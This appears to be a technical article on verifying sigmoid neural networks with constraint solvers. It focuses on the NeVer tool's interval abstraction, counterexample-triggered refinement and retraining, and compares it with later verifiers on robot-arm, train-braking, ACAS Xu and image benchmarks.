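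With six inputs instead of one, the solver may need many splits, so it matters how much it learns from each failure. The University of Freiburg lists conflict-driven learning and non-chronological backtracking among iSAT's techniques. After a contradiction, the solver identifies the bounds that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. In the example, the first contradiction yields the clause "x < 0, or o ≤ 0.4". The solver can also jump back over several decisions if they played no part in the contradiction. For instance, a conflict that involves only two of the arm's joints need not recur for every position of the other four.

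### What the two answers mean

If HySAT answers "unsatisfiable", the network is safe. Otherwise it returns an interval for every variable, which does not prove the network unsafe. Grundt and colleagues note that HySAT's successor often provides only a candidate solution, a box that might contain a solution. Even a true solution of the constraints may not be a real violation, because the abstraction allows outputs that the concrete network does not produce. For example, if we tighten the toy network's bounds to ±0.2 and keep p = 0.5, x = 0.4 satisfies all the constraints, because the abstraction's boxes allow z_1 = 0.74 and z_2 = 0.51 and hence an output of 0.23, outside the bounds. The concrete network's output at that input is only 0.091.

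HySAT can also return a spurious counterexample because it stops splitting intervals once they are narrower than a preset width, even if it has not confirmed that the remaining box contains a solution. Narrowing the sigmoid boxes does not fix this. NeVer doesn't need to distinguish spurious counterexamples caused by the solver from those caused by the abstraction, because its midpoint test catches both.

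### The cost of finer boxes

NeVer could start with very small boxes to reduce false alarms. Pulina and Tacchella tested this on the robot-arm network with the bounds ±0.65 m, on a 2.13 GHz dual-core PC with 4 GB of memory. The box counts below follow from the definition of the abstraction, and the other figures are their measurements.

| p | Boxes per neuron | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
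| 0.5 | 10 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 178 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 s |
| 0.005 | 2,676 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 s (about 27 hours) |

HySAT proved the bounds in a single loop in all three runs, so the extra precision gained nothing here, and the table shows only the computation it added. For comparison, HySAT took 14 seconds and 42 solver calls in total for the six checks that Pulina and Tacchella report for this network without retraining. In those checks p never fell below about 0.17.

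Even the smallest encoding is large for a network with only 13 quantities of its own: six inputs, three weighted sums, three sigmoid outputs and the final output. The other variables come from the translation into the solver's internal form. The number of clauses grows almost linearly with the number of boxes. Each additional box added about 53 clauses in the first step of the table and 55 in the second.

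Pulina and Tacchella estimate the size of an encoding by multiplying variables by clauses, and conclude that ten times the precision makes it at least a hundred times larger. This measure exaggerates the formula's growth, since the number of clauses increased 12-fold and then 15-fold. The running time grew much faster, by a factor of about 230 and then about 3,200. The last encoding was not extraordinarily large for this kind of solver. Herde (2011), in *Efficient Solving of Large Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*, reports that iSAT can handle formulas with some tens of thousands of variables. Most of the 27 hours must therefore have gone into searching rather than handling a bigger file.

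The toy example suggests a reason. If an implication has no effect until y lies inside one box, then narrower boxes force the solver to split the inputs into smaller pieces before it can deduce anything about z, even when a rough estimate of z would be enough. Because the sigmoid never decreases, the same boxes can instead be encoded with two one-sided rules per step, "if y ≥ s, then z ≥ σ(s)" and "if y < s + p, then z ≤ σ(s) + p/4", which also apply when y ranges over many boxes. Where deduction stalled above, these rules give z_1 ≤ 0.747 and z_2 ≥ 0.377, so o is at most 0.37 and the proof is finished without a split. It is unclear which encoding Pulina and Tacchella used, but one would expect running times to rise steeply, as theirs did, with one implication per box.

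Pulina and Tacchella concluded that NeVer should begin with coarse boxes and refine them only when necessary. The figures support this for their encoding.

### Giving the solver the sigmoid itself

HySAT could have checked the network without the boxes, because it supported transcendental functions. Fränzle and colleagues announced that support in 2007, three years before NeVer, in the paper that Pulina and Tacchella cite for HySAT. NeVer used the newer of two different solvers that have carried the name HySAT. The University of Oldenburg warns about the shared name, and the older solver was limited to linear arithmetic.

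Pulina and Tacchella cite the same paper for the undecidability of such functions. HySAT may stop with a candidate box instead of a definite yes or no, and NeVer already had a way to check those boxes.

Of the two exact encodings that Grundt and colleagues tried, the composed sigmoid needs a small rearrangement. Since iSAT has no division, they wrote z = 1/(1 + exp(−y)) as

1 = z · (1 + exp(−y)).

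The solver then has to pass bounds through an exponential, a sum and a product for every neuron. The dedicated operation has its own propagator, which narrows both variables directly. If y lies in [a, b], then z must lie in [σ(a), σ(b)], and bounds on z give bounds on y through the inverse function, ln(z/(1 − z)).

The backward direction makes a large difference. Take the toy network again with the tighter bound, and ask whether the output can exceed 0.2. For σ(2x) − σ(x) to do so, σ(2x) must be more than 0.2 above the smallest possible value of σ(x), and σ(x) must be more than 0.2 below the largest possible value of σ(2x). Each requirement narrows the range of x, which tightens the requirements in turn:

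| Range of x | Required σ(2x) | Required σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | above 0.469 | below 0.681 |
| −0.062 to 0.757 | above 0.684 | below 0.620 |
| 0.387 to 0.489 | above 0.796 | (not needed) |

In the last row x is below 0.489, so σ(2x) cannot exceed 0.727 and the requirement cannot be met. This proves the upper bound without splitting, and the lower bound follows by symmetry. NeVer's boxes at p = 0.5, however, allow a false violation. Thrun's validity interval analysis relied on the same back-and-forth narrowing.

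HySAT is unlikely to check a larger network as quickly. The toy network has one input, which both neurons share, so a bound on either neuron immediately restricts the other. If a weighted sum has six inputs, a bound on the sum restricts each input only as far as the other five allow, so the solver has to split intervals far more often.

### The 2022 comparison on train control

In the train-braking test by Grundt and colleagues, who include iSAT developer Martin Fränzle, the exact encodings finished more runs than the boxes and were faster. With each unfinished run counted as four hours, the 64 runs took 4.87 days with the dedicated propagator, 5.74 days with the composed sigmoid and 7.14 days with the boxes. Time-outs make up most of these totals. Without them, the finished runs averaged about 8, 18 and 45 minutes respectively, although each encoding finished a somewhat different set.

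The networks had two outputs, between two and five hidden layers of 12 to 100 neurons, and three inputs: the speed v of a moving train, its position, and the position of a stationary train ahead. Their outputs had to indicate emergency braking if the moving train could not otherwise stop 400 m short of the stationary one. If d is the distance from the moving train to that stopping point, stopping there requires a deceleration of v²/(2d), and emergency braking is the correct output when this exceeds 0.7 m/s².

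Each of the four checks tested whether a network always advises braking over a different set of inputs. In one, the moving train was 20 km behind the other. Even at the top speed in the data, 83.4 m/s, it needs only about 5 km to stop, so a reasonable network would not advise braking and the solver should find a counterexample. Two other checks also covered these inputs, among many others, so any counterexample to the first check was also a counterexample to these two. Only the fourth required a proof that the network always advises braking. It placed both trains within the first 800 m of track at speeds above 25 m/s, which leaves less than 400 m for a stop that takes at least 446 m.

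Three quarters of the runs were therefore mostly searches for violations that should exist, whereas NeVer is mainly meant to prove that there are none. All the encodings did poorly on the 16 runs that required a proof. Only the exact encodings found proofs for two of the networks, one with two layers of 25 neurons and the other with two layers of 50. The box encoding ran out of time on one of these and ended with a candidate solution on the other, at which point NeVer would have checked the candidate and narrowed the boxes.

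Grundt and colleagues' design also differs from the 2010 one in using one implication per box, the form that stalls when a weighted sum ranges over several boxes. Their boxes cover a wider range than NeVer's and give each neuron 34 alternatives instead of ten, so their largest network had 17,000 boxes, against 30 for the robot arm at p = 0.5. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against fixed boxes in large networks than against NeVer's design, and Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper reports no run with the exact sigmoid that would settle the question for NeVer. Speed aside, solvers limited to linear arithmetic can also use Grundt and colleagues' boxes, which is an advantage over the exact sigmoid.

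Grundt and colleagues dropped the boxes after this round and tested the exact encodings on harder problems. They first had to repair iSAT's preprocessing, whose running time grew exponentially with the number of terms in a sum. This had made the weighted sums, supposedly the easy part of a network, a serious obstacle in practice. The solver had been storing long sums as unbalanced trees, and balancing them reduced the solving time as well.

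The harder train check covered speeds from 20 to 80 m/s and trains already less than 400 m apart. Within four hours, the dedicated propagator finished 8 of the 16 networks and proved 6 of them safe. The composed sigmoid finished 4 and proved 2 safe. The largest networks proved safe had 200 hidden neurons, in two layers of 100 or four layers of 50. The much smaller network with two layers of 25 was not proved safe, so size was not the only factor.

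The last test checked whether each of two networks for recognizing handwritten digits kept its classification of an image when every pixel could change by up to 1% of its range. Both networks had 784 inputs; one had 588 hidden neurons and the other 1,176. For each of 20 images, the solver had to rule out each of the nine wrong digits separately, which made 360 problems for the two networks. It solved 119 with the dedicated propagator and 118 with the composed sigmoid, and ran out of time on the rest, so the dedicated propagator had no real advantage on these problems. Grundt and colleagues recommend building one only for activation functions that occur often enough to justify the work.

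### Networks inside a control loop

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) used iSAT3, a successor to HySAT, to study a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They extended the solver to cope better with the resulting constraints. Ehlers (2017) reports in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that the problem was already challenging for networks with 26 nodes.

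The task is different from the one for the train networks, so although this result looks much worse than their 200 neurons, the two are not directly comparable. To check a controller, the solver has to follow the system through time, which it does by bounded model checking. The University of Freiburg's *isat3 manual* (2016) gives a small example in which a number starts at 0.5 and alternately gains 2 and halves. To find out whether the number can exceed 3.5, iSAT3 tries zero steps, then one, then two, and so on until it finds a solution at five, where the number reaches 3.625. Each step adds another copy of the constraints. For the cart, each copy includes the whole network and the nonlinear equations of the cart and pole, so ten steps with a 26-node network involve 260 nodes. NeVer's safety property needs only one copy, because an MLP has no memory.

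## Spurious counterexamples and refinement

When HySAT returns a box of inputs, NeVer still has to find out whether the concrete network breaks the bounds there. Pulina and Tacchella put the solver inside a loop that does this. The program receives the training examples, the settings for the network and its training, the safety bounds [l, h], a starting value for p and a refinement rate r above 1. It then follows these steps:

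1. Train the network on the examples.
2. Build the abstract network for the current p.
3. Ask HySAT for inputs at which the abstract network can leave [l, h]. If there are none, report SAFE and stop.
4. Otherwise, run the concrete network on the midpoint of the box that HySAT returned. If the output lies outside [l, h], report UNSAFE and stop.
5. If the output lies within the bounds, treat the counterexample as spurious, divide p by r and go back to step 2.

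The midpoint test takes very little computation because it runs a very small network once. An output outside the bounds proves a real violation, but an output within them shows only that the midpoint itself is safe. For example, the toy network ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) violates the bounds ±0.14 for every x above about 0.77. If the solver returned the box from 0.6 to 0.8, the midpoint 0.7 would give 0.134, and NeVer would classify the counterexample as spurious, even though x = 0.8 in the same box gives 0.142.

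### Results on the robot arm

For the robot-arm network, Pulina and Tacchella started with p = 0.5 and r = 1.1. They first tried ±0.35 m, the range they wanted, and widened the bounds each time NeVer returned UNSAFE. Once they found a safe range, they tried to narrow it. The final values of p below follow from the number of loops, and the other figures are their measurements.

| Bounds | Verdict | Loops | Final p | HySAT time | Total time |
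|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 m | UNSAFE | 8 | 0.257 | 1.01 s | 1.95 s |
| ±0.45 m | UNSAFE | 9 | 0.233 | 2.10 s | 3.15 s |
| ±0.55 m | UNSAFE | 12 | 0.175 | 5.66 s | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | SAFE | 11 | 0.193 | 4.99 s | 6.16 s |
| ±0.6 m | SAFE | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 s | 0.79 s |
| ±0.65 m | SAFE | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 s | 0.80 s |

The tightest proved bounds are 64% wider than the desired ones, and Pulina and Tacchella concede that this would not be very satisfactory in practice. Most of the excess comes from the network, not the verification. NeVer found an input that produces an output beyond ±0.55 m, so no sound method could have proved bounds of ±0.55 m or tighter, and ±0.55 m is already 57% wider than desired.

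The two shortest runs spent most of their time outside the solver, probably on training, which is the algorithm's first step and takes 0.64 seconds. If each run included training, comparing the rows assumes that training produced the same network every time, as it would with a fixed random seed.

The checks at ±0.55 m and ±0.575 m needed the most loops. These bounds lie on either side of the network's true limit, the largest absolute output it can produce. A safe bound is harder to verify when the margin between it and that limit is smaller. At ±0.6 m the margin is at least 0.025 m, and the coarsest boxes were precise enough. At ±0.575 m it is less than 0.025 m, so NeVer had to narrow the boxes until their error was smaller than the margin.

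When a bound is unsafe, the difficulty is finding a real violation. Fewer inputs exceed the bound as it approaches the true limit, but a coarse abstraction still makes many harmless inputs look like violations. In the positive half of the toy network's domain, real violations lie above x = 0.77 for the bound 0.14, but only above about x = 0.96 for the bound 0.149, so a midpoint is much less likely to be one. Narrower boxes help here too, because they remove harmless inputs from those the solver can return.

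Individual checks also became slower near the limit. HySAT averaged 0.13 seconds per loop at ±0.35 m and 0.47 seconds at ±0.55 m.

### Triggered and guided refinement

In the basic loop, a spurious counterexample only triggers refinement. Step 5 then narrows the boxes of every neuron by the same factor, wherever the counterexample lay. Pulina and Tacchella therefore called their method counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement (CETAR). They took the idea from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), in which the counterexample also determines what to refine. A variant of NeVer also retrains the network on the spurious counterexample.

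In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed CEGAR for hardware and programs with finitely many states. Their abstraction groups states and allows a step from one group to another if some state in the first has a step to some state in the second. A path through the groups can therefore combine steps that no real run could take in succession.

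In one example, a program has twelve states in four groups of three, and the abstract model contains a path through all four groups. To test this path, the algorithm follows the program's actual steps from the starting states. It reaches states 4, 5 and 6 in the second group and state 9 in the third, but state 9 has no step into the fourth group. State 7, also in the third group, does have such a step, but the program cannot reach state 7 along this path. The path exists only because the abstraction treats states 7 and 9 as one. The algorithm therefore splits the third group to separate them and leaves the other groups unchanged.

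Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. They used a faster method that may create more groups than necessary but always removes the counterexample. Two existing model checkers failed on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, but their system needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

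A guided version of NeVer would narrow only the boxes that caused the spurious counterexample. For the bounds ±0.2 and p = 0.5, the toy network has a spurious counterexample at x = 0.4, where the abstraction allows outputs up to 0.247. The weighted sums there are 0.8 and 0.4. Halving only the two boxes that contain these values lowers the largest allowed output to 0.180, which removes the counterexample in one refinement and raises the two neurons' total from 20 boxes to 22. NeVer's own rule takes three refinements to remove it and raises the total to 32.

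The guided rule leaves a separate false alarm at x = 0.6, which could require another round, whereas uniform narrowing works on all false alarms together. The choice hardly matters with three hidden neurons, but in a large network uniform narrowing adds boxes to many neurons that did not contribute to the counterexample.

### Smaller boxes that do not fit inside the larger ones

Narrowing the boxes uniformly does not guarantee steady progress, because the new boxes need not lie inside the old ones, contrary to what Pulina and Tacchella claimed. This already happens at NeVer's first refinement, when p drops from 0.5 to 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.4545.

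With p = 0.5, a weighted sum of 0.48 lies in the step that begins at 0, and the box is [0.5, 0.625]. With p = 0.4545, a new step begins at 0.4545, just below 0.48, and the box becomes about [0.612, 0.725]. The new box is narrower, but its upper bound is 0.1 higher. The true value is 0.618, so the old upper bound was nearly exact and the refinement made it worse.

This can create false alarms. The next table gives the largest output the abstract toy network allows at each of two inputs. An output above 0.2 violates the bounds of ±0.2.

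| p | Largest output at x = 0.4 | Largest output at x = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.125 |
| 0.455 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.413 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 0.376 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| True output | 0.091 | 0.058 |

The first refinement does not remove the counterexample at x = 0.4, and it adds one at x = 0.24, an input that the coarser abstraction handled correctly. Neither problem makes a verdict wrong, since every box still contains the curve. They can only add rounds, and precision still improves in the long run as the boxes become lower.

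One simple remedy is to halve p each time instead of dividing it by 1.1. Every new step would then fit inside an old one, so the boxes would be nested except near the points where the tails begin. The other is to keep the old boxes as constraints. Since the old and new boxes both contain the sigmoid, so does their overlap, which at 0.48 would be [0.612, 0.625]. This guarantees that no refinement loses precision anywhere, but the solver has to handle more constraints.

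### Whether the loop ends

An exact solver always decides correctly whether there is an input for which the abstract network can leave the bounds, and returns such an input if one exists. With an exact solver, whether NeVer stops depends on how close the network's true outputs come to the bounds.

If every output stays inside by at least a margin m > 0, NeVer eventually reports SAFE. No midpoint can break the bounds, so the loop cannot end with the wrong verdict, and once p ≤ 4m/Σ_j |c_j| the abstract network has no violations left. Starting from p_0, this takes at most k refinements, where k is the smallest whole number (not below zero) with

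k ≥ ln(p_0 Σ_j |c_j| / (4m)) / ln r.

For the toy network with the bounds ±0.2, the output weights have a total size of 2 and the margin is 0.0503. With p_0 = 0.5 and r = 1.1, the right-hand side is 16.8, so NeVer needs at most 17 refinements. Halving the margin would add about seven more. The obstacle is therefore usually the solver's time per round rather than the number of rounds. A single check of the robot-arm network at p = 0.005 took about 27 hours, and the loop would reach that precision after 49 refinements.

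Suppose the network's largest output equals h exactly. The network is safe, but at the input where the output reaches h, the abstract interval normally extends slightly beyond h for every p. The solver then finds a violation in every round, the midpoint test shows it is spurious, and the loop never ends.

An unsafe network can also keep the loop running forever. Its abstraction always has a violation, so NeVer cannot wrongly report SAFE, but the solver may never return an input at which the concrete network fails. With the toy network and the bounds ±0.14, the solver could return inputs slightly below 0.77 every time. As p shrinks, the outputs at these inputs must get closer to 0.14, but they never have to exceed it. In the robot-arm runs, however, NeVer found a real violation within 12 loops each time.

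This second gap is easy to close by testing the concrete network on an ever finer grid alongside the loop. Because the network is continuous, its violations fill a region of positive volume, so the grid would eventually include one. A stopping rule would also handle the exact-equality case. If NeVer stopped once (p/4) Σ_j |c_j| fell below a chosen tolerance δ, it would either have proved the bounds or have found an input whose true output comes within δ of breaking them. With δ set to a millimetre, that result would be nearly as useful to an engineer as a definite verdict.

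HySAT is not exact, and its unconfirmed candidate boxes are another reason the loop may continue without reaching a verdict. Any verdict the loop does reach is correct apart from rounding errors, because SAFE follows from the consistency of the abstraction and UNSAFE from an actual run of the network.

### The word "complete"

Pulina and Tacchella describe their procedure as "a complete abstraction-refinement algorithm". They may have meant only that it covers the whole process from training to verdict, but "complete" has a stricter meaning in the verification literature. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm complete if it terminates on every query, and sound if its answers are always correct. By these definitions, NeVer is sound but not complete.

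CEGAR is complete in its original setting because the system has finitely many states. Each split produces smaller groups, and a group with one state cannot be split again. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) states that the scheme is sound and complete for networks if the underlying verifier is, and if finitely many refinements restore the original network. NeVer's boxes do not meet the second condition, because no finite number of them can match a smooth curve exactly.

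Networks with the ReLU activation max(0, x) do not have this problem, since ReLU consists of two straight pieces and a solver can represent it exactly by considering each piece separately. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds a refinement loop on this fact. The loop starts with loose constraints for all neurons and gradually makes more of them exact. It tests the solver's candidate input on the real network, much as NeVer's midpoint test does. If the candidate is spurious, the next refinement adds exact constraints for some of the neurons where the candidate violated them, which is guaranteed to exclude it. Each set of constraints also allows only what the previous set allowed, so refinement never loses precision.

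It is not known whether a complete algorithm, one guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer, can exist for verifying sigmoid networks in general. Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks whose activations include the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent is equivalent to the decision problem for real arithmetic with the exponential, which Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s and which was still open when they wrote.

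NeVer's networks have only one hidden layer, however, and for these the question is decidable under mild assumptions about the weights, as *Verisig* (2018) shows in a study of control systems that contain neural networks. A change of variable makes the reason visible. If z = exp(−x), the toy network becomes

ν = 1/(1 + z²) − 1/(1 + z) = z(1 − z) / ((1 + z)(1 + z²)).

The output can then exceed 0.2 exactly when z(1 − z) > 0.2(1 + z)(1 + z²) for some z between exp(−1) and exp(1). The exponential now appears only in the two end points, and Tarski had shown that polynomial inequalities are decidable. The same substitution works for several inputs if the weights are rational, although constants such as exp(−b_j) need extra care. It fails for a second hidden layer, which applies the exponential to sums of sigmoids. So NeVer's incompleteness comes from its loop, and a complete method for its class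 of networks is possible in principle, though it could be far too slow to use.

*Verisig* also argues that the problem for deeper sigmoid networks is δ-decidable, meaning it becomes decidable if one relaxes all the constraints by a small rational number δ. The stopping rule above relaxes the problem in a similar way.

### Guided refinement in later verifiers

The closest guided counterpart to NeVer came twelve years later, in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022). The paper presents a method for proving that an image classifier keeps its answer when, for example, fog or a change of brightness alters the picture. A second neural network generates the altered images, and such networks often end in sigmoids. The method encloses each sigmoid between straight lines. After a spurious counterexample, it tightens the enclosure only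 in the region around that counterexample, aiming to exclude it while adding as few cases as possible. According to the paper, existing verifiers for sigmoid networks abstract the activation once and cannot continue if the proof fails. NeVer is an exception, since it had refined its sigmoid boxes in 2010.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies CEGAR to the network's structure. The abstract network has fewer neurons than the original, and refinement restores some of the removed neurons. The method is for ReLU networks and proves upper bounds on an output. It first splits each neuron into up to four copies, so that raising a copy's value either always raises the network's output or always lowers it, and all of the copy's outgoing weights have the same sign. It can then merge two neurons of the same kind. For neurons that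 raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights. The merged network's output is therefore never below the original's, so an upper bound proved for it also holds for the original.

The algorithm uses a spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split off from a merged one. In one example, three neurons receive the first input with weights 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron uses 4. At the counterexample, where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged one has the value 4. The algorithm multiplies the error in the weight by the error in the value, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so it splits off the first. One split may not be enough to exclude the counterexample, but the new output always lies between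 the original output and the previous abstract one. Finitely many splits restore the original network, so the loop terminates if the underlying verifier always does.

Elboher and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They compared the verifier Marabou with and without abstraction, with a limit of 20 hours per check. On 90 checks of specific properties, abstraction raised the number solved from 35 to 58, and the median time on checks that both versions solved fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. On 900 checks of whether small input changes could alter the advice, abstraction lowered the number solved from 893 to 805, although the median time on checks that both versions solved fell from 15 seconds to 0.026.

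They also call NeVer's refinement step "arbitrary", which is slightly unfair because the step follows a fixed rule, but the counterexample indeed does not affect which boxes become narrower.

A weakness of the merging scheme is that its initial copying can make the network four times larger before any merging begins. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduced this to a factor of two and added a second way to simplify. Their tool, NARv, can replace a neuron with a constant. If raising the neuron's value raises the output, the constant is the highest value the neuron can take. In their small example, where the true output is 5, merging two neurons gives 15 and replacing one neuron with a constant gives 7. Refinement reverses these steps, starting with the one that has the largest error at the counterexample, until the counterexample is gone. The steps depend on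 one another, so NARv records which of them it can safely reverse at any point.

On a network for recognizing handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, NARv cut Marabou's average time from 7,085 seconds to 972 and solved all 25 problems instead of 22. With changes of up to 0.05, it solved 20 instead of 7. On the easiest problems, with changes of up to 0.02, abstraction raised the average time from 60 seconds to 100. Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with two versions of Elboher's tool on 900 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of one hour. For the largest input changes, NARv solved 886, and the other two solved 327 and 233. The abstract networks on which NARv succeeded had 229 hidden neurons on average, while those of the other two had 884 and 684, more than the 300 in the original network.

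These gains come from smaller networks and guided refinement together, and neither experiment shows how much the guidance contributes. Two other studies address that question more directly, including one on NeVer2, NeVer's successor.

*Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) adds a CEGAR variant to NeVer2, which verifies ReLU networks. NeVer2 can treat each neuron either exactly, as two cases, or loosely, by enclosing the bent ReLU line in a triangle. Its existing "mixed" method goes through the layers in order and uses the exact treatment for the neurons with the largest triangles. The new variant first runs a loose analysis of the whole network. If the result includes forbidden outputs, the variant picks one and searches by random sampling for an input that produces something close to it. If that input does not cause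 a violation, the variant ranks the neurons by combining their estimated contributions to its output with their triangle areas. It then repeats the analysis once, treating the highest-ranked neurons exactly.

Demarchi and Guidotti tested nine combinations of network and property from ACAS Xu, all of them safe, and allowed every method six exact neurons. The mixed method proved all nine. Because the search for counterexamples is random, they ran each of two guided versions ten times per problem. These succeeded in 58 and 55 of 90 runs, with no clear advantage in speed. They attribute the guided versions' weaker results to timing. Treating one neuron exactly changes the triangles in later layers, and the mixed method accounts for this as it goes, whereas the guided versions choose all their neurons in advance. The result is therefore evidence against this way of using counterexamples more than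 against guidance in general.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead uses the counterexample at every split. Its method, DRG-BaB, works inside the verifier α-β-CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If the resulting bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases by the sign of one neuron's input. The choice of neuron largely determines how many cases the verifier must check.

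The verifier already computes a linear lower bound w·x + b on the safety margin, which must stay positive. DRG-BaB takes the input that minimizes this bound. This is always a corner of the input box, with each input at its lower end if its weight is positive and at its upper end if its weight is negative. If the real network is safe at that corner, DRG-BaB scores every neuron by multiplying its influence on the bound by the gap between the enclosing line and the true ReLU at that point. It counts only gaps below the upper line, because the verifier can adjust the lower line without splitting.

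DRG-BaB can split a neuron whose input range is narrower than another's. Suppose two neurons have the same influence, but the first one's input ranges from −2 to 18 and the second one's from −4 to 4. At the counterexample, their inputs are 8 and 0. The upper line lies 1 above the ReLU for the first neuron and 2 above it for the second, so DRG-BaB splits the second.

Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. The table gives averages over the problems in each image-recognition benchmark.

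| Benchmark | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, DRG-BaB | Time, BaBSR | Time, DRG-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 9.80 s | 7.07 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 40.66 s | 29.37 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 25.18 s | 30.90 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 8.53 s | 9.64 s |

A few hard problems dominate the averages, so the fall from 1,699 branches to 8 overstates the typical improvement. The median on that benchmark fell only from 1 to 0. On CIFAR-10 Wide, DRG-BaB was at least as fast on 93% of the problems but had the worse average.

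To test how much the counterexample contributes, they also measured the gaps at the centre of the domain instead of at the counterexample. On CIFAR-10 Deep the average number of branches rose only from 8 to 11, so nearly all of the gain remained without the counterexample. On CIFAR-10 Wide it rose from 52,884 to 79,847. The measure of influence mattered far more. When they computed it from the real network's gradients instead of the abstraction's linear bounds, the average on CIFAR-10 Deep rose to 310,939.

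## Retraining the network on spurious counterexamples

Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to improve the network itself. They call this repair, a term they borrowed from earlier work on adaptive agents. NeVer adds the counterexample to the training data and trains a new network, for which it may be able to prove tighter bounds.

At a spurious counterexample, small errors in the hidden neurons would be enough to push the output out of bounds, so a slightly less precise network might violate the bounds there. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that such weak spots of the abstract network could also be critical for the concrete one.

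How weak the spot is depends on the width of the boxes. Since the abstract output at a single input has width (p/4) Σ_j |c_j|, it can exceed h only if

ν(x) > h − (p/4) Σ_j |c_j|.

For the toy network ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) with bounds ±0.2, p = 0.5 requires only ν(x) > −0.05. More than half of the domain meets this condition, including inputs whose output is far below 0.2. With p = 0.2, the condition is ν(x) > 0.1, which holds only for x above about 0.45. Coarse boxes therefore allow almost any input to be a spurious counterexample, and refining them restricts spurious counterexamples to inputs closer to the network's extremes.

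### Examples with the correct label

In their first repair experiment, Pulina and Tacchella took the labels from the robot simulator. NeVer had proved the original network safe for ±0.575 m, and they used the spurious counterexample from the first loop of that check. For that input, the network's output was 0.484 m, while the simulator gave the true coordinate as 0.17 m. They added this example to the original 141 and trained a new network.

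For comparison, they trained ten more networks, each on the original data plus one random input with its correct label. They then repeated the procedure, starting from the data that included the first counterexample.

| Round | Bounds proved with the counterexample | Bounds proved with a random example |
|---|---|---|
| First | ±0.4 m | ±0.47 m to ±0.6 m |
| Second | ±0.355 m | ±0.4 m to ±0.56 m |

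Adding two examples brought the provable bounds almost to the desired ±0.35 m. If the choice of example made no difference, the network trained on the counterexample would have had a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten others in one round and a 1 in 121 chance of doing so in both. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although there was only one such network per round, on a single problem.

The network's error on the first counterexample was 0.314 m, more than two and a half times the largest error in the leave-one-out test. The counterexample counted as spurious only because NeVer was checking bounds of ±0.575 m, and it violated the desired bounds of ±0.35 m. The first round therefore shows the value of correcting a large error, but it is weaker evidence for retraining on inputs where the network was already accurate.

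Random inputs are also a weak comparison, because a designer could quickly run the network on 10,000 random joint positions and add the one with the most extreme output to the training set. Pulina and Tacchella did not try this, so it is unclear whether finding a useful example required a solver.

Before the second round, NeVer had proved a bound of ±0.4 m for the network trained with the first counterexample. None of the ten comparison networks, which received another random example, improved on that bound, and at least one fell back to ±0.56 m even though the new example was correct. Pulina and Tacchella warn that retraining may lose bounds that NeVer could prove before. They also say they have no precise theoretical explanation for why the counterexamples help.

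### Examples labelled by the network itself

Most applications have no simulator to supply the correct label, so Pulina and Tacchella also built a version of the loop that needs no outside labels. After a spurious counterexample, NeVer narrows the boxes as before, adds the input to the training data with the network's own output as its label, and trains a new network. The label needs no extra computation because the midpoint test has already produced it.

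| Bounds | Verdict | Loops | Training time | HySAT time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 m | UNSAFE | 11 | 7.31 s | 1.65 s | 9.50 s |
| ±0.4 m | UNSAFE | 7 | 4.68 s | 1.81 s | 6.74 s |
| ±0.425 m | UNSAFE | 13 | 8.74 s | 1.52 s | 24.93 s |
| ±0.45 m | SAFE | 3 | 1.92 s | 1.10 s | 3.11 s |

The original network violated the ±0.45 m bounds, so the proof in the last row required a different network, which NeVer obtained after adding only two examples. The new bounds are 28.6% wider than the desired ones, compared with 64% before repair, but looser than the ±0.4 m achieved earlier with a single correctly labelled example.

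Pulina and Tacchella also tried repair without refinement, keeping p at 0.5 throughout. NeVer again proved the ±0.45 m bounds, but it needed 36 loops and 59.12 seconds. They attributed the extra time mainly to retraining. NeVer added 35 examples, equal to about a quarter of the original data, and Pulina and Tacchella considered the risk of overfitting high. The coarse boxes probably contributed to the number of loops because they produce less informative counterexamples and can prove the bounds only for a network whose outputs stay well inside those bounds.

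### Why the network's own answers might help

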